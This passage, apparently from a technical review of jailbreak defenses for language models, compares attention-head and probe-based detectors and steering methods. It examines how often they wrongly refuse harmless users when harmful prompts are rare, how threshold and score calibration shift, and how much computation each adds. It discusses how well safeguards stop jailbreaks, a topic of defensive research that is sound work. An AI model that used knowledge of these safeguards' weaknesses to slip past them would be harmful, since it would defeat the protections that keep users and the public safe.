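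Token Highlighter, which let through about as many jailbreaks as sharpening did, kept the average AlpacaEval win rate at 82.9%. SmoothLLM, which garbles the prompt, cut it to 66.1%. Hu, Chen and Ho did not test sharpening on an over-refusal set, so extra refusals would show up only if AlpacaEval's ordinary requests happened to trigger them.

Huang and colleagues tested head dropout on four models with seven benchmarks. Of the 28 scores, 18 fell, nine rose and one stayed the same. The largest fall was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on the science test ARC, and most changes were within the margin of error. The falls outnumber the rises by enough to suggest a small real drop in performance. Huang and colleagues can't tell whether the drop comes from the dropout or from the limited set of ordinary instructions they used in training. Repeating the same training without dropout would separate the two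 effects.

### False alarms when harmful prompts are rare

A detector can look nearly perfect in a test and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm in real use. Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts that are harmful, $t$ the share of harmful prompts the detector catches, and $f$ the share of harmless prompts it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged prompt really is harmful is

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

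Suppose a detector catches 95% of harmful prompts and flags 2% of harmless ones. On a balanced test set of 1,000 prompts, it flags 475 of the 500 harmful prompts and 10 of the 500 harmless ones, so about 98% of its flags are correct.

Now suppose only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Among a million prompts, 1,000 are harmful, and the detector catches 950 of them. It also flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless prompts, which is 19,980. Only 950 of its 20,930 flags are correct, or about 4.5%. The detector hasn't changed, but harmless prompts now outnumber harmful ones so heavily that most flags are false alarms. For half its flags to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 harmless prompts.

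The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and the true share will vary between services. But harmful prompts usually make up a far larger share of test sets than they would of ordinary traffic. Yin and colleagues describe all ten of their detection datasets as half harmful and half harmless, though three have an odd number of prompts and so can't be split exactly in half.

One of those three is ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 prompts from real user conversations. The training-free detector often did much worse on it than on collections of attacks. With Gemma-27B, for example, its macro-F1 was 0.437 on ToxicChat and 0.966 on SALAD-Bench. If most ToxicChat prompts are harmless, as in ordinary use, false alarms could explain part of this gap.

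Rare harm also affects the choice of threshold. Yin and colleagues pick the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data. If half of that data is harmful, this threshold will be too low for a service where harm is rare, because the validation data produces fewer false alarms per correct alarm than the service would.

### Blocking, partial steering and a second check

If the detector in the example blocks everything it flags, it blocks about 21 harmless prompts for every harmful one. Each harmless prompt has a 2% chance of being blocked, however rare harmful prompts are. Someone who sends 20 harmless prompts a day would have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block each day, if the errors were independent.

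The errors would mostly affect people whose harmless questions sound dangerous, such as nurses asking about overdoses or novelists asking about poisons. Suspending accounts at the first flag would be harsher still, because 87% of users would have been flagged at least once after 100 harmless prompts.

Partial steering makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user may still get some help. But counts of false refusals may make partial steering look better than it is, because a reply steered partway toward refusal can be evasive or awkward without counting as a refusal. Song and colleagues did not measure the quality of such replies separately.

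AISA's risk score also has a different meaning in real traffic than in training. The probes trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. If a score $q$ gives the correct probability of harm on that mixture, the odds of harm in traffic with a harmful share of $\pi$ are

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid q)}{1-P(\text{harmful}\mid q)}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

AISA forces a refusal at a score of 0.85, which in training means odds of about 5.7 to 1 that the prompt is harmful. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the odds fall to about 0.0057 to 1, or a probability of 0.6%. The real figure is probably higher, because AISA's training set included many harmless prompts chosen to look harmful, and ordinary prompts should score that high less often. But a provider still can't read a score of 0.85 as an 85% chance of harm.

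Sending flagged prompts to a second check before blocking them reduces the number of harmless prompts blocked. If the second check has the same error rates as the detector and its mistakes are independent, it confirms about 903 of the 950 harmful prompts that the detector flagged and wrongly confirms about 400 of the 19,980 harmless ones. About 69% of blocked prompts are then harmful, compared with 4.5% when the detector is used alone. The two checks together catch 90% of harmful prompts instead of 95%, and the second check runs on only about 2% of traffic.

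In practice, the two checks won't be fully independent, since a question about killing a Python process could mislead both. A second check based on the text and its context, as in Google's design for Gemini, would probably help more than another probe on the same activations. Referring flagged prompts to a second check also makes a low threshold more practical, because most false alarms then use some computing time instead of denying the user an answer.

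### Computing cost

The defenses differ greatly in how much computation they add to each request. Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM, which don't work on selected heads, are included for comparison.

| Defense | Extra work per prompt | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Training-free detector | A few calculations on activations the model already produces | Very little |
| AISA | The same, plus a beam search when steering | About 4 kilobytes for the probes, more during beam search |
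| Attention sharpening | No extra passes | None |
| DETAM | A step to locate the request, which can double the time | More if a separate model does it |
| Head dropout and ASGuard | None after training | None after training |
| Token Highlighter | One extra forward pass and one backward pass | About double |
| SmoothLLM | 20 runs instead of one | None if the runs take turns |

AISA's most computationally demanding step is its beam search, which keeps several candidate replies and picks the most promising. Keeping four candidates, for example, would roughly quadruple the computation needed to write the reply. The search runs only when the risk score is in the steering range, so ordinary prompts should seldom trigger it.

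Hu, Chen and Ho's estimate of the overhead from sharpening doesn't include the work of adding it to a commercial service. These services often use optimized software that computes attention without storing each token's share. Sharpening would need a modified version of that software, which might be slower.

Token Highlighter's backward pass mainly increases memory use. By Hu, Chen and Ho's formula, an 8-billion-parameter model handling 1,000 tokens needs about 18 gigabytes without a defense and 36 with Token Highlighter. A careful implementation might need less, since the method uses gradients for the prompt tokens and doesn't have to store them for all the weights.

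Almost all of DETAM's extra computation comes from locating the request, because changing attention in a few heads takes little work. Li and colleagues estimate that this step doubles the time, which may be too high for long replies. The locator generates only 20 tokens, so for a 200-token reply it adds about 10% to the tokens generated, plus a second reading of the prompt. But the reply can't begin until the locator finishes, and in a very short exchange that wait could be longer than the time the model needs to answer.
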